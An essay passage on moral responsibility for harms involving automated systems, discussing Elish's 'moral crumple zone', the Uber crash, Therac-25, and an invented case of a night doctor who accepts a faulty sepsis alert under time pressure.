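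Within days of the Arizona crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were disabled while Uber's software was driving.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly after sudden, widely reported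 accidents, before anyone has had time to investigate.

The person nearest to the failure sometimes deserves the blame. The Detroit detective who sought a warrant for Robert Williams had time to look for other evidence and did not. Calling him a moral crumple zone would excuse him too easily. He differs from the pilots in how much he could have done with the time and information he had.

Elish's argument is compatible with a responsibility gap, because people may blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The gap can even lead to a crumple zone. When nobody clearly deserves blame, a grieving family or an embarrassed hospital may still look for a culprit, and the person whose name is on the decision is the easiest to find.

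### A night doctor with two minutes

In an invented case, a doctor covering several wards alone at three in the morning receives an alert that a patient probably has sepsis and needs a litre of intravenous fluid at once. She has two minutes before she must leave for another emergency, and she accepts the recommendation. But the patient has heart failure, so the fluid builds up in his lungs and he dies.

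According to the gap argument, nobody deserves blame, because the maker could not foresee this output and the doctor could not check it. Whether that is true depends on facts the argument leaves out:

| What the inquiry finds | Does the doctor deserve blame? | Does anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| The heart failure was on the first screen of his record, and she did not look | Yes, though the rush reduces it | Perhaps the managers who left her so little time |
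| It was in a scanned letter that takes ten minutes to find, and managers knew she would have two | No | The managers, if they could have added staff or limited the alerts |
| The maker knew that the software ignores scanned letters and did not tell the hospital | No | The maker |
| Nobody had diagnosed it, the hospital had tested the software, and staffing was reasonable | No | No one |

Only the last row describes a case where no one is culpable, and even then the hospital has to explain the death and look for similar cases. The second row may be the most common in practice, and a manager could easily have foreseen it before the software went live. If the software raises 30 alerts a night and a proper check takes ten minutes, the checks take five hours of one doctor's shift.

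Elish's argument may apply to all four versions. The computer's log shows the doctor's name, the time and the word "accepted", but probably not that she had two minutes or how many other patients were waiting. An inquiry that starts from the log will therefore look at her first. Gitau recommends requiring clinicians to confirm AI recommendations explicitly and on the record. This could help a hospital find patterns of error, but it could also put more of the blame on clinicians, as in Elish's crumple zone, unless the record includes the conditions under which they confirmed.

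She could also get into trouble for rejecting the alert if it was correct and the patient died of untreated sepsis. The inquiry, like a jury, would see only the rejection that went badly. It should ask what else she could have done in two minutes, such as telling a nurse to check the patient again in 15 minutes, and whether the software offered any choice besides accept and reject.

Before any such death, a hospital could name a senior doctor who accepts responsibility for the alert and has the power to change its threshold, add staff or switch it off. The family would then have someone to question in every version of the case. The senior doctor would deserve blame only if she left the alert running when she knew, or should have known, that the night doctor had two minutes for a ten-minute check.
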